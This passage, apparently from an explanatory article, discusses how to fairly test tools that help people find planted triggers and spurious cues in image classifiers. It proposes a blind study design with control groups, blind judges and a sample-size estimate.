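Casper saw the stripes as the tines of a fork, but he already knew that the trigger was a fork. He thought people who understood the tools would do better, which is plausible because they would know how a tool tends to distort objects. Researchers could test this by showing the same images to experts and ordinary participants who don't know the trigger, and asking both groups to describe the images in their own words. The "bowl" answers show that a score depends on the judge's skill as well as the tool's quality.

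The search for the four secret triggers is closer to such a test, because the teams had no list of options. But according to the competition report by Casper and colleagues, the teams were looking for four natural feature trojans, and the organisers did not hide which labels these affected. The teams could also practise on 12 known triggers in the same network. A developer with an ordinary classifier does not know which labels to examine, how many faults there are or what kind of cue causes them.

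More recent tools such as SpurLens (2025) and SPELUNKA (2026) list possible cues automatically, so nobody has to think of them first. However, their results do not show whether a developer reading the list would pick out the cues that matter.

### What a realistic blind test would need

In a more realistic test, researchers would give each participant one classifier and say only that it might have a fault. Some classifiers should have no planted cue, so that the researchers can measure false alarms. The others should have planted cues that occur with the correct label, as forks do with pasta, and are about as strong as natural biases. The validation pictures should have the same bias as the training pictures, and participants should have no clean network for comparison.

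Participants should write down what they suspect in their own words and say how confident they are. They should also be free to test and revise their suspicions, as a developer would. One student in the study by Johnson and colleagues asked for a way to retrieve other pictures to check whether a description was right. The researchers suggest that tools should look for pictures that contradict a suspicion, since people may otherwise notice only the evidence that supports it.

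A control group should have the same classifier, pictures and amount of time, but no debugging tool, because people can find some faults without one, as the 12 students who noticed the snow did. The participants should also know the subject. A radiologist is more likely than a programmer to realise that a mark on an X-ray has no medical meaning, though a programmer may be better at interpreting a synthetic image.

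Judges who do not know which tool a participant used should decide whether each description matches the planted cue. If a description doesn't match, the researchers should collect new pictures and check whether the participant has found a natural bias.

Such a test would need many participants. Suppose 35% of people find the fault without a tool and 50% find it with one. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, if each person examined one classifier. Comparing nine tools with a control group would take about 1,700 people, all with enough training to debug a classifier.
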